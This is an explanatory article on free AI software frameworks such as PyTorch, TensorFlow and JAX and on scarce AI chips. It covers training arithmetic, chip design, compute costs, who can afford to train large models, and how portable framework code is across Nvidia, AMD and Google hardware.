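# Free AI software and scarce AI chips: how a concentrated hardware supply chain limits who can train large models

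## What are AI frameworks and AI chips, and how are they used together?

The artificial intelligence behind chatbots and image generators consists of neural networks, which are long sequences of simple arithmetic whose results depend on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Building one takes both software and hardware. An AI framework is a software library for writing, training and running neural networks. The best-known frameworks, PyTorch, TensorFlow and Keras, are free to download. An AI chip, also called an accelerator, is a processor designed for the parallel arithmetic of neural networks. Nvidia's H100 cost about $34,000 at its release in 2022, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research institute Epoch AI. The most advanced AI projects need tens to hundreds of thousands of such chips, and the leaders of most major AI companies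 have said publicly that they want more than they can get.

### What a framework does

Frameworks store everything in a neural network, including its parameters, as tensors. A tensor is an array of numbers, which can be a single number, a list, a table, or a block with more dimensions. A photograph, for example, becomes a tensor of pixel values. Frameworks provide fast operations on tensors and ready-made layers, the standard blocks people use to build networks. They also perform automatic differentiation, which calculates how much a small change in each parameter would change the network's error.

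A network with only two parameters is enough to show how this works. It takes a number x, multiplies it by a parameter w₁, replaces the result with zero if it is negative, and multiplies what is left by a second parameter w₂. Suppose that x is 2, w₁ is 0.5, w₂ is 3, and the right answer is 5. One training step then goes as follows:

1. The forward pass computes the output. The middle value is 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the output is 3 × 1 = 3.
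2. A loss function measures the error. With the squared error, the loss is (3 − 5)² = 4.
3. The backward pass applies the chain rule of calculus, starting from the loss. The loss changes at a rate of 2 × (3 − 5) = −4 per unit of output. The output changes by 1 per unit of w₂, so the gradient for w₂ is −4. It changes by 3 × 2 = 6 per unit of w₁, so the gradient for w₁ is −24.
4. The update subtracts from each parameter its gradient times a small learning rate, here 0.01. That moves w₂ to 3.04 and w₁ to 0.74.

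With the new parameters, the output is about 4.50 and the loss has fallen from 4 to 0.25. Training repeats this step many times on different examples.

A training step takes five lines of code in the sample PyTorch loop in Ba Alawi's *A Comparative Survey of PyTorch vs TensorFlow for Deep Learning* (2025). The whole backward pass is a single command, which is the same whether the model has two parameters or a hundred billion. Keras wraps the entire loop in one instruction. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell, two MIT researchers who interviewed 23 people about open-source machine-learning software, write that programmers standardised differentiation early because it has many tedious steps and hardly varies from one model to the next.

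Frameworks also spread the work of training large models over many chips. In the simplest setup, every chip holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the examples. The framework then averages the gradients across all the chips so that the copies stay identical after each update. When a model is too big for one chip's memory, the framework has to divide the model itself, either by giving different layers to different chips or by splitting single tensors. TorchTitan, a PyTorch library for training at this scale, combines five ways of dividing the work, known as forms of parallelism, according to the PyTorch Foundation's *PyTorch Conference North America 2026* (2026). The software also has to keep track of the training data if the number of chips changes. In one test on a model with a billion parameters, an add-on called Zephon let developers stop a run on 16 chips and resume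 it on 8, 32 or 64, with exactly the same batches of training data each time.

### Who made the frameworks, and who runs them

*Optimization Methods and Software for Federated Learning* (2025) dates Keras and TensorFlow to 2015 and PyTorch to 2016. François Chollet, a Google engineer, wrote Keras. Google released TensorFlow, and Facebook, now Meta, released PyTorch. Keras began as a simpler layer on top of other frameworks. It could run on Theano and CNTK as well as TensorFlow, according to DevClass' *TensorFlow splits off Keras, hits 2.6 with lots of security fixes*. Google made it the standard interface of TensorFlow 2.0 in 2019. The current version, Keras 3, again works with several frameworks, and its developers publish their releases separately, as TensorFlow (2025) announced.

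TensorFlow and PyTorch initially competed on convenience. TensorFlow 1 users defined the whole computation as a fixed graph before running it, so errors tended to appear late and far from the line that caused them. PyTorch ran each operation immediately, like ordinary Python code. Researchers preferred that, and TensorFlow 2.0 adopted the same style.

All of this software comes under permissive licences. TensorFlow and Keras use Apache 2.0, and PyTorch uses a BSD-style licence. Anyone may use the code, change it and sell products built on it, provided they keep the copyright notices.

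Google runs TensorFlow itself, and its staff lead the work on Keras. PyTorch has been run more independently since September 2022, when Meta transferred it to the new PyTorch Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit consortium for open-source software. In *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation to Accelerate Progress in AI Research* (2022), Meta promised that a board including AMD, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud would make decisions openly. The foundation had 33 member organisations by February 2026 (PyTorch Foundation, 2026). Although PyTorch is free to use, its automated testing alone costs more than $1.5 million a month, and Meta and Amazon contribute the most, followed by Nvidia and AMD (PyTorch Foundation, 2026).

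Several of the firms that pay for the free framework also sell chips or rent them out. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell think this is no coincidence, because a popular framework helps its sponsors recruit, increases demand for the computing that cloud companies sell, and gives sponsors a say in which hardware it supports best.

PyTorch is the usual choice for new work in 2026. *PyTorch vs. TensorFlow* (2026), by the programming-tools company JetBrains, reports that 85% of deep-learning papers at the top AI conferences use PyTorch. On Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, PyTorch has been overtaking TensorFlow since late 2023, according to *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025). JetBrains also quotes market data that show TensorFlow still ahead, probably because companies keep using older systems built with it. Google's *What's new in TensorFlow 2.21* (Kuppala and Witcher, 2026) limits future TensorFlow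 work to fixes and compatibility updates, and points developers of generative AI to Keras 3, PyTorch and JAX, a Google framework from 2018. A TensorFlow revival therefore seems unlikely. *Building the Open Intelligence Layer* (Simpson, 2026) reports three PyTorch releases in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

### Training, inference and matrix multiplication

Training sets a model's parameters from data. Inference runs the trained model, for example to answer a question, and needs only the forward pass. Both consist mostly of matrix multiplication.

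The first layer of Ba Alawi's sample network turns 32 numbers into 10. For a batch of 64 examples, the layer multiplies a 64-by-32 table of inputs by a 32-by-10 table of parameters. Each of the 640 entries in the result takes 32 multiplications and 32 additions, counting one addition for a constant term, for a total of 40,960 operations. Replacing the negative results with zero takes 640 more. The imbalance grows with the number of inputs, since a layer with 10,000 inputs needs about 20,000 operations per entry before that final step. During training, the backward pass through a layer in the middle of a network needs two more table multiplications of the same size, one to find the gradients of the layer's parameters and one to pass the error back to the previous layer. A training step therefore takes roughly three times as much arithmetic as a forward pass on the same examples.

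None of the 640 entries depends on any other, so a machine with enough arithmetic units could compute them all at once. An ordinary processor has a few dozen powerful cores, suited to running varied instructions in sequence. AI chips have thousands of small units that do the same calculation in parallel. Graphics processing units (GPUs) already had this structure, because drawing a picture also means repeating one calculation for many points. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, explains that Nvidia's data-centre GPUs keep some features for other work, such as genomics, whereas Google designed its tensor processing units (TPUs) specifically for deep learning.

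The framework connects the programmer's code to the chip. When a line of PyTorch code calls for a matrix multiplication, PyTorch picks a kernel, a small program that performs that operation on a particular kind of chip. The chip then runs the kernel on tensors already in its memory. Kernels for Nvidia chips rely on CUDA, Nvidia's own programming platform.

An AI chip's speed depends on how quickly it can read data from memory, as well as how quickly it can do arithmetic. A chatbot first processes the user's whole prompt at once, which keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy. It then writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again for each token. A model with 100 billion parameters, each stored in one byte, takes up 100 gigabytes. Nvidia's B300 can read 8 terabytes a second, enough to read those parameters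 80 times. Without some shortcut, one user therefore gets at most about 80 tokens a second from that chip, however fast its arithmetic. Operators reduce the problem by using each reading to generate tokens for many users.

### Inside an AI chip

AI chips look the way they do largely because they need fast memory. The word "chip" can mean either a single piece of silicon, properly called a die, or the finished device that contains several dies. Epoch AI describes the main parts of the device in an analysis of Huawei's chips.

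The logic die does the arithmetic. Manufacturers can't make a die larger than about 850 square millimetres, so designers who want more computing power in one device put dies side by side. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits next to the logic and consists of memory dies stacked to fit more memory into a small area. Connecting the two takes thousands of tiny wires, too dense for an ordinary circuit board, so both rest on an interposer, usually a thin slab of silicon that carries copper wiring and does no computing. A package encloses the assembly and connects it to the board below. Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, joins two large logic dies and eight stacks of HBM into what the company sells as one GPU. At full load, such a device draws around 1,000 watts, about as much as a microwave oven.

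Joining these dies is called advanced packaging. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC calls its version CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate) and used it for the H100.

### How people count compute

Compute is the amount of computation that someone has available or has used. Its basic unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with fractional parts. The first layer of Ba Alawi's network thus took 40,960 FLOP. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). An H100 performs at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers, or about 1.7 × 10²⁰ in a day at that speed.

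A chip's quoted speed means little without the number format used, such as 8-bit, because halving the bits in each number roughly doubles the speed. Numbers with fewer bits are less precise, but developers have found that neural networks tolerate the lost precision well, and the common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or even 4.

Chips differ so much that a plain count of them can mislead, so researchers often convert counts to H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* takes the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second, divides it by the H100's, and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. For chips that cannot do 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI uses their 16-bit speed.

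The H100-equivalent measures a chip's theoretical arithmetic speed. It leaves out memory, the links between chips and the quality of the software, all of which can matter a good deal. Huawei's Ascend 950DT counts as roughly half an H100, yet it reads its memory about as fast, so the conversion probably understates how well it generates a chatbot's answers. Immature software has the opposite effect, making the conversion overstate a chip's performance. Epoch AI now also publishes an index for inference that accounts for memory and communication between chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by that index, while 8-bit compute grew only 2.6-fold. The H100-equivalent is a better measure for training, which keeps the arithmetic units busier, but it is still rough.

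### From design to data centre

Many companies help produce an AI chip before a framework can use it. A designer such as Nvidia or Google spends a year or longer turning a list of requirements into a detailed layout, using specialised design software. Other firms supply the machines and materials for production: very pure silicon wafers, chemicals and gases, the stencil-like masks that carry the layout, and the lithography machines that print it with light, the most advanced of which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV). A foundry, which manufactures chips to other companies' designs, then builds the circuits on each wafer in hundreds of steps, any of which can spoil the result. Memory makers produce the HBM stacks separately. A packaging plant cuts the wafers into dies, tests them, and joins the good ones to the memory on an interposer. Finally, server makers mount the packages on boards and in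 racks, and a data-centre operator provides the network, cooling and electricity that let thousands of them work on one model. Analysts call the steps nearer the raw material upstream and those nearer the finished model downstream, and a shortage at any step holds back everything downstream of it.

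## If the software is free, why can so few train a large model?

A student with a laptop can download the same version of PyTorch as an engineer at a leading AI company. Only the engineer can train a large model, meaning here a general-purpose model whose training needs thousands of AI chips or more. The usual explanation has four premises:

1. Training a large model takes a framework, AI chips, data, skilled people and electricity, all at the same time.
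2. These inputs substitute poorly for one another. Extra data, for instance, does not make up for missing chips.
3. When inputs substitute poorly, the scarcest one limits what anybody can produce.
4. The framework is free to everyone, while the chips are scarce and expensive.

If all four premises hold, only those who can get the chips can train large models, even though the frameworks are free. AI Now Institute's *What is “compute”, and why does it matter?*, a primer from about 2023, supports the first premise. It adds that developers need more specialists as their computing bills rise, because people learn to get the most out of scarce hardware mainly by working with it.

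### How far can one input replace another?

Economists use production functions to describe how inputs combine into output. In a fixed-proportions function, extra of one input can't make up for a shortage of another, so a baker with flour for ten cakes and eggs for one can make only one cake. In other functions, a producer can replace some of one input with another. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily the producer can do this, and it is zero for a fixed-proportions function.

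Suppose a laboratory starts with one unit of software quality (S) and one unit of compute (C), which together yield one unit of output. Its software then becomes a hundred times better, but its compute stays the same.

| How the inputs combine | Formula | Output after the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed proportions (elasticity 0) | the smaller of S and C | 1 |
| Poor substitutes (elasticity 0.5) | 2 ÷ (1/S + 1/C) | 1.98 |
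| Cobb-Douglas (elasticity 1) | √(S × C) | 10 |

If software and chips are poor substitutes, output can never exceed 2, however good the software gets. Only the Cobb-Douglas function lets software make up for missing chips without limit, so the argument from scarce chips is weakest there. Cobb-Douglas is a common choice in economics, and Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell connect it with AI governance researcher Allan Dafoe's "AI production function", whose inputs include compute, talent and data.

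Even under Cobb-Douglas, free software would not put the student level with the company, because both have it. If two laboratories each have 100 units of software and one has 10,000 times as much compute, that one produces 100 times as much output. Free frameworks raise everyone's output, but the ratio would be the same if both laboratories had poor software. The second premise therefore matters for whether a small group can train a large model at all, but it doesn't affect the ratio between small and large groups' output.

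People who reject the argument usually raise one of three objections. Some say that hardly anyone needs to train a model from scratch, since people can adapt one with published parameters. They don't dispute the four premises, but they question why the conclusion matters. Others dispute the claim that inputs substitute poorly for one another, saying that better code and algorithms get more out of each chip. A third group disputes the fourth premise, pointing out that anyone can rent chips by the hour, so the scarce input is money.

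Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell object that a production function usually treats its inputs as independent, although AI software and hardware depend on each other. A framework needs a compiler to translate its instructions, and the compiler depends on the chip. They prefer a Wardley map, a diagram that shows which capabilities depend on which others. Their objection makes it harder to say how much software and hardware each contribute to a model, but it does little to change the position of those without chips, because a framework is of little use without hardware that can run it.

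### One training run, worked through

A common estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens. The forward pass takes two operations per parameter for each token, and a full training step takes about three times that.

Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

An H100 can perform at most 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. In practice it spends part of its time waiting for data, so suppose it manages 40% of that, or about 396 trillion. The run then takes 1.6 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds, or about 4.4 million chip-hours. Using the same framework code, a group with 16,000 chips could finish in 11 or 12 days, while a group with eight would need 63 years, even if the model fit in their memory.

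For Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens, the rule gives 3.79 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 3.8 × 10²⁵. This match is weak evidence for the rule because Meta may well have used it too. Chip-hours are a better test. The model card on Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* page lists 7.0 million H100-hours for the 70-billion-parameter version, or about a century on eight chips, and 39.3 million for all three sizes together. The 70-billion-parameter version was also trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so the estimate of 4.4 million chip-hours was too low. By this count, Meta's chips averaged about 25% of their top speed on that model. Restarts, failures and later fine-tuning probably explain part of the shortfall.

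Even if perfect software ran the chips at 100% of their top speed, the run would still take 1.8 million chip-hours, or 25 years on eight chips. Code that keeps chips busier can save a lot of money, but the chips' top speed limits how much it can help. Better training methods, which need fewer operations for the same result, have no such obvious limit, so they are a more serious challenge to the argument that scarce chips limit who can train large models.

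Training for longer on fewer chips doesn't help much either. Epoch AI estimates that a training run longer than about nine months is a mistake, because a developer who starts later with better chips and algorithms finishes ahead. Finishing the example run in nine months takes about 670 H100s, which cost $23 million at the release price of $34,000 each. The AI Now Institute estimates that building a large model on chips from older manufacturing processes costs at least 33 times as much as building it on the newest chips.

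The point about renting is stronger. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. At that price, Meta's 7 million chip-hours would cost $10.5 million to $21 million, which plenty of companies could pay.

However, that buys only the final run. Before that run, developers test ideas at small scale, generate training data and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu estimated that final runs made up 9.6% of total spending on research computing at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax. The error bars are wide and the estimates cover only three companies, but the share was small at each. If the same ratios applied to a 70-billion-parameter model, its developer would need roughly $46 million to $220 million of computing in all. A newcomer who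 copies methods that already work could spend less.

So it is fair to call money the barrier for a model of this size, as long as some provider has thousands of connected chips free at the same time. That condition gets harder to meet as models grow.

### The largest runs

The largest known run is about 150 times the size of the example. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, took an estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI data published by Our World in Data in December 2026. The cluster of 16,000 H100s that finished the example in under 12 days would need almost five years to train it. The top seven models on the list all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google.

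Such figures are rough. Where developers don't publish their compute, Epoch AI estimates it from the model's size and training data, from the hardware and how long it ran, or, failing that, from the model's performance. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* gives error bands of a factor of 3, 10 or about 31 in either direction, depending on the level of confidence. About half of the notable models in the database have no figure, including many of the newest leading ones, so a larger run than GPT-6 Astra's may already exist.

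The reported hardware fits a run of this scale. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called GPT-6 Astra the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs. Plans already exist to bring 400,000 online. At around 1,000 watts each, 100,000 such chips draw about 100 megawatts before cooling. That is about a tenth of the capacity of today's largest AI data centres, which Epoch AI puts at nearly a gigawatt.

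At the rents and the 40% efficiency used above, the run's 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take 660 million H100-hours and cost $1 billion to $2 billion. OpenAI probably paid less, because it used newer chips that do more arithmetic per dollar. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's cost estimates up to July 2026, before GPT-6 Astra came out. By then the most expensive run had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023.

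Those estimates spread the price of the hardware over its working life and charge each run only for the time it uses. But a developer needs the whole cluster at once. At the H100's release price, 100,000 chips cost $3.4 billion, not including buildings, networking or power. Either the developer or a cloud company that expects years of rent has to raise that money.

Epoch AI estimates that since 2020, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year and the cost of training them 3.5-fold. Together, these rates imply that each operation gets about 30% cheaper every year, so a small developer can train a bigger model each year on the same budget. The developer still falls behind the frontier quickly, because the share of a frontier training run that a constant budget covers shrinks by more than two-thirds each year.

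The final training run does not always use more compute with each new model. OpenAI used less for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, because the company had found better uses for the later stages of training. But chips mattered no less, since OpenAI's spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Anthropic's spending has risen even faster. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts its spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's figures include the cost of serving customers, so they overstate what training takes, but a newcomer competing at the frontier has to match much of the remaining spending.

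### What universities and small companies can train

The AI Now Institute reported that the largest university model had used 1% as much compute as the largest industry model. At fivefold growth a year, that puts universities almost three years behind. The comparison dates from around 2023 and covers the best-equipped academic project, so it gives little information about an ordinary department.

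A research group with eight H100s, running at 40% of top speed for 100 days, gets 2.7 × 10²² FLOP. By the 6 × parameters × tokens rule, that is enough to train a model with a billion parameters on about 4.6 trillion tokens. This would be a real language model and useful to study, but the group's compute is only about 0.003% of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. The group can investigate how training works and test new methods at small scale, but it can't find out for itself whether those methods still work at the scale where companies use them.

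Nonprofit groups have gone further, and their models have found users. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) compares monthly downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, as of late May 2025. Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters had 6 million downloads, Pythia, from the nonprofit EleutherAI, had 900,000, and the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, another openly developed model, had 29,000. Downloads also depend on marketing and on whether other software supports the model, so these figures don't isolate the effect of compute. Still, Tan and colleagues note that well-funded private companies did the initial training of all the strongest and most popular open models.

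Start-ups usually depend on larger companies for their chips. The AI Now Institute found that they need computing credits or another contract with a big cloud provider because building their own facilities costs too much. Google has said that 70% of generative AI start-ups use its cloud, but the institute advises readers to treat that figure with caution.

Some smaller companies, such as MiniMax and Z.ai, train their own models. MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing in a year, all of it on cloud services, and Z.ai spent $216 million, mostly on computing from outside providers. In 2024, OpenAI spent 35 times as much as MiniMax and 23 times as much as Z.ai. So a developer doesn't need billions of dollars to train large models, but it needs far more than a university grant or an ordinary start-up's first round of funding.

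The number of models above a fixed threshold has also grown. In 2023, GPT-4 became the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* counts over 30 at that scale. More than half of the known large-scale models came from the United States and a quarter from China. How few developers can train a large model therefore depends on the threshold for "large". Quite a few can now train what only OpenAI could in 2023, though very few can train what OpenAI trains today.

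### Open software and closed resources

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West published the best-known critique of "open" AI in *Nature* in 2024. They argue that with traditional open-source software, the code is most of what a user needs. Someone who downloads a free text editor can run, change and share it with an ordinary computer. Building AI also takes data, labour and large amounts of computing, resources they described in an earlier version of the paper, quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2023), as "pooled in the hands of a few large tech companies". People nonetheless apply the promises of the open-source movement, such as wider access and more competition, to AI systems that cannot fulfil them. Openness can make a system easier to inspect, reuse and extend, but it does not by itself give anyone the means to build a rival.

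Calculations of what a training run requires support them on this point. Their case is less persuasive about open software in general, since many people want to use or study a model rather than build a competitor to GPT-6 Astra. The AI Now Institute's primer isn't independent support for their case, because Whittaker co-founded the institute and West helps run it.

Tan and colleagues reach a similar view from economics. A pure public good is something that nobody can be kept from using and that one person's use doesn't diminish. Open models come close, but they are useless without private complements such as compute and energy. Tan and colleagues compare open models to a free library with so many books that visitors can't find anything without hiring a guide, so the guides decide who gets to read them. Their remedy is public infrastructure, not less openness.

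Widder, Whittaker and West also think that companies gain from giving frameworks away. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell found support for this in interviews, along with benefits beyond recruitment, cloud sales and influence over hardware. One is that outsiders improve the sponsor's products. Meta's image captioning, for example, got much better because the company shared PyTorch. Another is that start-ups use free software to gather a community that later pays for services. Hugging Face gave away a popular package for running language models, and in 2022 it began taking in more cash than it spent by charging people to train and run models and by advising large firms.

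Sharing the work also saves money. In *The Business of Open-Sourcing Artificial Intelligence*, Osborne (2025) studied how companies work together on PyTorch and TensorFlow even when they compete in the market, a practice known as co-opetition. He also used 43 donations of AI software to the Linux Foundation to classify companies' reasons for "democratising" AI. Every competitor needs a framework, and none loses much if the others have it too, because the advantage lies in chips, data and people.

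People also release free software for reasons other than self-interest. Soumith Chintala, who co-created PyTorch, said that Facebook's research group had one aim, to "solve AI", and that this meant helping others work on the problem. Travis Oliphant wrote NumPy, a free library for numerical computing, as a public service and against his colleagues' advice. These accounts come from the people involved and may flatter them, but Oliphant, at least, was not selling chips or cloud services.

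### What free frameworks have spread

Even so, frameworks have spread skills very widely. Everyone Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell interviewed called free machine-learning software a crucial part of their work. Someone who learns PyTorch at a university can use the same tool at a leading laboratory, and several major contributors began as ordinary users before the project's sponsor hired them. Training requires skilled people as well as chips, and frameworks have made those people less scarce. But knowledge of how to run thousands of chips together remains rare, since few people ever get to practise it.

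Frameworks have also made it easier to build networks of a given size. Around 2012, a network with a million parameters was a considerable engineering feat. By 2022, a researcher with the right hardware could download one with more than 170 billion. This change came partly from better chips and partly from frameworks, which handle most of the work of dividing a model between machines for the researcher.

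Free AI frameworks have also changed research methods. PyTorch's immediate execution made it practical to build networks whose structure varies from one input to the next. The Tree-LSTM, for example, follows the grammar of each sentence and was very awkward to express as a fixed graph. Because most researchers use the same few tools, they can also run and build on one another's code. By 2025, GitHub and Hugging Face each held more than a million open AI projects, according to Osborne, though development and use of the models are very uneven.

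For most users, small models and shared skills and methods probably matter more than the ability to train a frontier model. They also help the companies that train frontier models. A large company can hire people trained on the free framework and use 100,000 chips to run methods that academics tested on eight. The academics can read any papers the company publishes, but they lack the chips to run its experiments.

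### Does free software increase demand for chips?

When one of two complementary goods gets cheaper, people tend to buy more of the other. Free frameworks should therefore increase demand for AI chips, and cloud companies appear to rely on this. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell think it plausible that many people use Google's Colab, a service for running code on Google's machines, because of TensorFlow.

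The size of the effect is unclear. Five companies were using about 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Companies of that size could afford to write their own frameworks, as Google and Meta did, so most of their demand would exist even if PyTorch had never been free. Good software also reduces the number of chips a job needs, although the savings may encourage people to take on bigger jobs.

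Free frameworks may matter more for their effect on which kind of AI people choose to work on. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell compared PyTorch with Fast Downward, the most popular free tool for automated planning, a branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions without relying on neural networks. PyTorch users can usually solve a problem with one web search, while Fast Downward was tricky to install and answers were hard to find. On the job site Indeed, over 15,000 advertisements mentioned deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, and eight mentioned automated planning. Deep learning is also more useful for many purposes, so the tools can't explain the whole difference, but frameworks like PyTorch do make it easier to choose deep learning, the approach that needs the most chips.

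Sara Hooker, a computer scientist cited by the AI Now Institute, calls this kind of advantage the "hardware lottery", in which a research idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is the best idea. She expects the cost of trying other ideas to rise as chips become more specialised. If she is right, free frameworks have made scarce chips more important by drawing many researchers into work that depends on those chips.

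## How well does framework code run on chips from different makers?

A PyTorch program names the type of chip it should use in a single word, such as "cuda" for an Nvidia GPU or "tpu" for a Google TPU. A group that can't get Nvidia's chips has to do more than change that word to use another maker's, because the framework relies on several more layers of software, and every family of chips needs its own version of them. Nvidia has been building its version, CUDA, for almost twenty years. Investors and engineers often call CUDA a moat, meaning that customers stay with Nvidia because moving their software would cost too much.

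### From a line of PyTorch to the chip

In PyTorch, the matrix multiplication in the first layer of Ba Alawi's sample network is `y = x @ w`, where x holds the inputs and w the parameters. On an Nvidia GPU, the line sets off these steps:

1. PyTorch translates the line into a standard operation from ATen, its internal library of tensor operations.
2. The dispatcher, a kind of switchboard inside PyTorch, checks which device holds the two tensors. During training, it also records the multiplication for the backward pass. It then calls ATen's version of the operation for Nvidia GPUs.
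3. That version passes the tables' sizes, number format and memory addresses to cuBLAS, Nvidia's library for matrix arithmetic.
4. cuBLAS contains many kernels for matrix multiplication and picks one that should be fast for tables of this size on this model of GPU.
5. Nvidia's driver puts the kernel in the GPU's queue. The ordinary processor running the Python program moves on to the next line without waiting for the result.
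6. The kernel divides the 64-by-10 result into tiles. For each tile, it copies the matching parts of x and w from HBM into a small, fast memory on the logic die, multiplies them in circuits designed for matrices, and writes the results back.

In eager execution, PyTorch's default, every operation goes through these steps separately. The next operation, which replaces negative results with zero, has to read all 640 numbers from memory and write them again. PyTorch's developers added `torch.compile` in 2023 to avoid this repeated reading and writing. Its first part, TorchDynamo, captures a series of operations as a graph. TorchInductor then generates kernels that perform several operations in one pass, a technique called fusion. For GPUs, it writes these kernels in Triton, an open-source language that OpenAI released in 2021.

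### What CUDA supplies

CUDA began in 2007 as an extension of C++ for writing kernels. It now also includes compilers, debugging tools and libraries of ready-made kernels. Besides cuBLAS, the most important library for AI is cuDNN, which implements common neural-network operations such as convolution and attention.

Another library, NCCL, moves data between chips. Its best-known operation is the all-reduce, which adds up numbers from every chip and gives each chip the total. *From the NYU Ultracomputer to Modern Exascale* (Ericson, 2026) gives the example of three processors that each contribute a 1 and all get back a 3. Training uses the all-reduce to combine the gradients from all the copies of a model. Nvidia also sells network switches that add the numbers as the data passes through, which reduces traffic. A buyer who leaves Nvidia may therefore have to replace the network software as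 well as the kernels.

Nvidia publishes NCCL's source code, but cuBLAS, most of cuDNN and the program that produces the GPU's final machine code are proprietary. Only Nvidia can change these, although anyone can download them.

To match this, a rival chipmaker needs fast kernels for hundreds of operations, each in several number formats, and many of those operations need another kernel for the backward pass. The best kernel also depends on the sizes of the tensors and of the chip's memories, so the chipmaker must redo much of the work for each new generation of chips.

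### The 2023 test of portability

In *The Grand Illusion*, Mince, Dinh and colleagues (2023) measured how much of each framework worked on different hardware. They ranked all the functions in PyTorch (2,898), TensorFlow (2,718) and JAX (1,091) by how often they appeared in a large collection of Python code from GitHub. From each framework, they took the 20 most used functions and five random ones from each tenth of the ranking. After dropping or replacing functions without a usable test, they had 63 to 65 per framework.

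For each function, they adapted tests written by the framework's own developers so that everything ran on a single device, then ran the tests on an Nvidia T4 GPU and a third-generation TPU. A function failed partially if it passed only some of its tests.

| Framework | Failed on GPU: partially / completely | Failed on TPU: partially / completely |
|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 8% / 14% | 15% / 14% |
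| PyTorch | 3% / 5% | 27% / 17% |
| JAX | 0% / 2% | 0% / 3% |

The study became known for finding that a framework can lose more than 40% of its key functions on other hardware. This figure comes from PyTorch on TPUs, where 44% of functions failed at least partially, though only 17% failed completely. Among the 20 most popular functions, the failure rate was 46%. The most common cause was that nobody had written a kernel for the operation on that chip.

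Functions that did work were often much slower on the TPU. Of the PyTorch functions that could be timed on both devices, 81.4% took more than ten times as long. Sorting with `torch.argsort` took 948 milliseconds instead of 0.157, about 6,000 times as long, while a standard convolution took only 1.5 times as long.

These numbers overstate the problems a developer training a model would have had. The tests were tiny, so one-off work such as compiling a kernel or moving data took up much of the running time, whereas a long training run spreads that work over millions of steps. The tests were also strict. TensorFlow failed 22% of them even on an Nvidia GPU, and about a fifth of the TPU failures in TensorFlow and PyTorch came from functions that ran but gave less precise results than the test allowed.

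JAX, however, ran 97% of its functions on the same TPU, and 91.8% of those timed were faster there than on the GPU, so the chip itself wasn't the main problem. Google had designed JAX around XLA, its compiler for TPUs, while PyTorch's support for XLA was added later. The gap between the two frameworks therefore came mostly from how much engineering had gone into connecting each one to the chip, and more engineering could close it.

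### HIP, Triton, XLA and PJRT

AMD took the most direct approach and imitated CUDA. Its open-source platform, ROCm, includes HIP, a dialect of C++ so close to CUDA's that a script can convert much of the code by changing names. PyTorch's *HIP (ROCm) semantics* (2021) explains that PyTorch deliberately keeps its `torch.cuda` commands on AMD hardware, and programs still call the device "cuda". Existing code therefore needs few changes, if any.

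HIP translates source code, so it can't convert cuBLAS, a matrix library whose source Nvidia keeps private. AMD had to write its own. Translated kernels can also be slow. For example, Nvidia's GPUs run threads in groups of 32, while AMD's data-centre GPUs use groups of 64, so a kernel written for groups of 32 may leave part of an AMD chip idle.

Triton avoids some of this by letting programmers write a kernel as operations on whole tiles of data. A compiler for each type of chip then decides how to divide the work among threads and where to keep the data. The same Triton code can run on Nvidia and AMD GPUs, though programmers often still have to adjust tile sizes.

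Google's XLA compiler turns a whole graph of operations into a program for a particular chip. Frameworks describe the graph to XLA in a common format, StableHLO. A second standard, PJRT, defines how a framework loads a chip's compiler and sends work to the chip. A shared standard cuts the number of connections needed between three frameworks and five kinds of chip from 15 to eight, because each framework and each chip connects to the standard once. Intel used PJRT to get JAX programs running on its GPUs within a few months, according to Google's *PJRT* (2023). Although the standard is open, a chipmaker can keep the code on its side secret.

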